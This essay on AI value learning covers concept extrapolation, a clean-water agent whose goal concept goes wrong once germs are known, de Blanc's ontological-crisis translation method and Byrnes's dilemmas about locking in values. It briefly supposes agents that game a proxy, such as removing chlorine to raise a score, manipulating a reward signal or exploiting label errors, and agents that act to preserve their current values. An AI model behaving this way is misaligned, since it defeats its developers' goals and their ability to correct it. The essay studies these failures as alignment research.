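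Byrnes considers path-dependence a minor danger compared with what he calls concept extrapolation. A concept such as human flourishing is a loose set of associations that usually go together. New technology or ideas can create cases where an action fits some associations well and others badly. The agent then has to extend the concept without guidance. It might form a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace the old concept with new ones it doesn't value, and become indifferent.

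He thinks people underestimate this problem because "human flourishing" partly means "good". Someone who asks whether a strange future counts as flourishing consults their own sense of what is good, so the concept seems to extend correctly on its own. An agent that has only the concept has no such sense to consult.

The best reply is that current language models already make sensible moral judgments about unusual scenarios. Byrnes answers that their training text is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so these scenarios are not really new to them. The models' answers show that a network can learn a good deal about how people extend a concept, but not how it would treat a situation unlike anything people have written about. Byrnes expects failures there to be blatant, though he admits he has no crisp argument for this.

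### Fixing the value or fixing the concept

In the two-unit network, training can change an agent's choices without changing how much it values its goal concept. Suppose the agent picks whichever option has the higher concept score, h₁. Option A is the input (1, 0) and option B is (0.8, 1.5). Their scores are 1 and 0.8, so the agent picks A. The unprotected training step changes the scores to 1.25 and 1.375, so it now picks B. The agent values the score as before, but training has changed what the score measures.

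A value function that has stopped learning is a frozen readout, so experiments on today's networks support part of this argument. Dingeto's frozen probes soon became inaccurate, but Prasad and colleagues' reward probes did not, so it is uncertain how quickly a fixed value function would become inaccurate. None of these networks was an agent with the concept as its overall goal.

Developers can refit a stale readout, but refitting doesn't determine what the concept should mean in cases the original didn't cover. Freezing the first row of W would prevent the switch from A to B, but the agent would apply the old notion, however crude, to every new situation.

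Byrnes considers whether developers could avoid this choice with a goal so precise that no discovery could make it ambiguous. He knows of no concept that is precise enough, safe for a powerful agent to pursue single-mindedly, and useful for protecting society against other dangerous AIs.

### An agent that supplies clean water

Suppose developers give an agent the goal of supplying clean water, and it learned the concept before it knew about germs. Let x₁ be 1 if the water looks, smells and tastes clean, and let x₂ be 1 if it is free of germs. The concept score is x₁, as in the original two-unit network:

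| Water | x₁ | x₂ | Old score | Score people would want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and free of germs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear but infected | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Disinfected, tastes of chlorine | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Foul and infected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fixing the concept gets the first and last rows right. It also stops the agent from gradually coming to count foul water as clean because foul water is cheaper to supply. But the agent would choose clear, infected water over safe water that tastes of chlorine, and it might remove the chlorine to raise its score. Learning about germs would not help, because the agent could predict that people would fall ill and still prefer the infected water.

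Clear but infected water is the input p that many of the earlier examples protected. A method that holds the score on p at 1 would preserve this mistake, and a more reliable method would be more likely to preserve it.

If developers fix only the value and let the concept learn, the first row of W could become (0, 1), which gives all four scores people want. However, the world model learns whatever helps it predict, and "water that people call clean" may help as much as "water that is safe to drink". The row could also become (1, −0.5), which would give infected clear water a score of 1 and germ-free clear water only 0.5.

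Developers might do better to define the goal by its purpose, as water that does not harm the people who drink it. Learning about germs, and later about the dangers of lead pipes, would then improve the agent's judgment without changing the goal. But the goal now depends on the concept of harm, which can also become ambiguous. If adding fluoride to water prevents tooth decay but some people object to drinking it, the agent can't determine from chemistry alone whether adding it harms them.

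### Translating the goal into a new description

Discovering germs adds a distinction to the agent's world model, but a larger discovery could replace the model's basic objects. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal may no longer refer to anything in the model. The set of objects and states that a model describes is its ontology, and de Blanc (2011) calls this problem an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

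pedrochaves and TerminalAwareness, in *Ontological Crisis*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki, give a believer's loss of faith as a human example. Wei Dai, another writer on the subject, argued in 2012 that this is at most a mild case, since other people and ordinary objects are still there afterwards. Moving to a world of microscopic particles changes far more. How well people cope with losing their faith may therefore say little about how an agent would cope with new physics.

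Developers could avoid the problem by defining the agent's goal in terms of its inputs, such as a reward signal, because these stay the same whatever theory the agent adopts. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about what the agent does to the world, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent might manipulate.

He instead translates the goal by matching each new state to old ones. His method looks for translations in both directions that let each model imitate the other as closely as possible:

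1. Translate a state of the new model into the old model.
2. Predict the result of an action there.
3. Translate the result back, and compare it with the new model's own prediction.

The method does the same starting from the old model, and also checks that matching states lead to similar observations. A new state can match several old ones with different probabilities, and its value is the average of theirs weighted by those probabilities.

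De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at one of the ends. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. Starting from ten random points, a program searched for the best translation between the old and new models. In the best result, the new ends matched the old ends, and the new middle cell was split almost equally between the old second and third cells. As one would hope, the right-hand end kept its value of 1 and the other cells got 0.

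The same translation works for a graded goal. If the old cells were worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones would be worth 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3.

This result comes from an actual calculation, but on a tiny problem. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it works only for a certain class of models and would need too much computation for large ones. The method also cannot identify which new distinctions matter to people. For example, if the water agent's new model separates clear water into infected and germ-free states, and both match the old state "clear", both inherit the same value.

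### Judging by the old concepts

A more cautious suggestion is to let the agent build any model but assign value only through its original concepts. It might come to model people as collections of cells, but it would still judge its actions by what happens to people. This is similar to using a frozen copy to score a newer model's text. The frozen copy can process the text directly, but this agent would first have to translate its new model's predictions into the old concepts, which is again de Blanc's problem.

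One objection to keeping the old concepts is that they may be crude. The agent could instead adopt a new definition once it gives the same answers as the old one on questions of value. This would allow harmless changes of description, such as a more exact theory of temperature, but it would also block any correction that changes those answers. The water agent's old concept gives clear, infected water a score of 1 and the better concept gives it 0, so the rule would reject the better concept.

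If the agent doesn't keep using its old concepts, its goal has to be attached to a new one. Choosing which one is the pointer resolution problem. A network learns a concept only as precisely as its training requires, so the goal may initially refer to an imprecise concept. After further learning, the water agent might have separate concepts for water that looks clean, water that is free of germs and water that passes an official test, all of which fit the original goal about equally well.

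The best reply is to keep the goal in the training signal throughout, instead of attaching it once. Training then pushes the network to learn the distinctions that matter to the goal, and developers can correct it as it learns. For the water agent, developers would label clear but infected water as unclean once people know about germs. But developers need a good specification of the goal to supply these labels, and an agent that keeps learning from labels can also learn to exploit their errors. Neither this reply nor the suggestion to judge by the old concepts has been tested.

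### Whether to keep updating

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) describes the same conflict as two dilemmas, one of which is the choice between over-sculpting and under-sculpting an agent's desires.

The other is about particular values, such as the belief that torture is bad. Unless developers lock these in, they cannot predict what the agent will want after large changes in technology and understanding. But locking them in rules out moral growth and makes the agent brittle when its understanding changes.

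Byrnes finds every option intuitively unacceptable, and says he kept rejecting approaches because of one side of a dilemma or the other. He now leans towards letting desires keep learning and leaving values unlocked, mainly because human societies already live this way.

That comparison somewhat supports his view, since people have revised many moral beliefs as they learned more. But people share many innate reactions, and others can usually resist someone whose values go wrong. A very powerful agent might lack those reactions and be too strong to resist.

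Byrnes also withdrew his 2025 use of human compassion as an example of how pausing the learning of desires in some situations can be useful. People learn to care about others mainly from those who are physically present, and do not unlearn this when those people are absent. He now thinks compassion works because the brain's reward responds to the right thing, the belief that others are happy. Pausing the learning of desires does not by itself make an agent kind, and he associates it with phobias and risk aversion.

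His favoured plan would postpone part of the problem by having the first such agents think about the dangers of advanced AI and discuss the options with people before anyone deployed radically new technology. He acknowledges that this would not postpone every crisis, since careful philosophical reasoning can also change an agent's basic concepts.

Byrnes also expects an agent to use foresight to preserve the values that matter to it. This would help only if those values are still good when the agent starts to protect them, so developers would need a way to keep them good until then.
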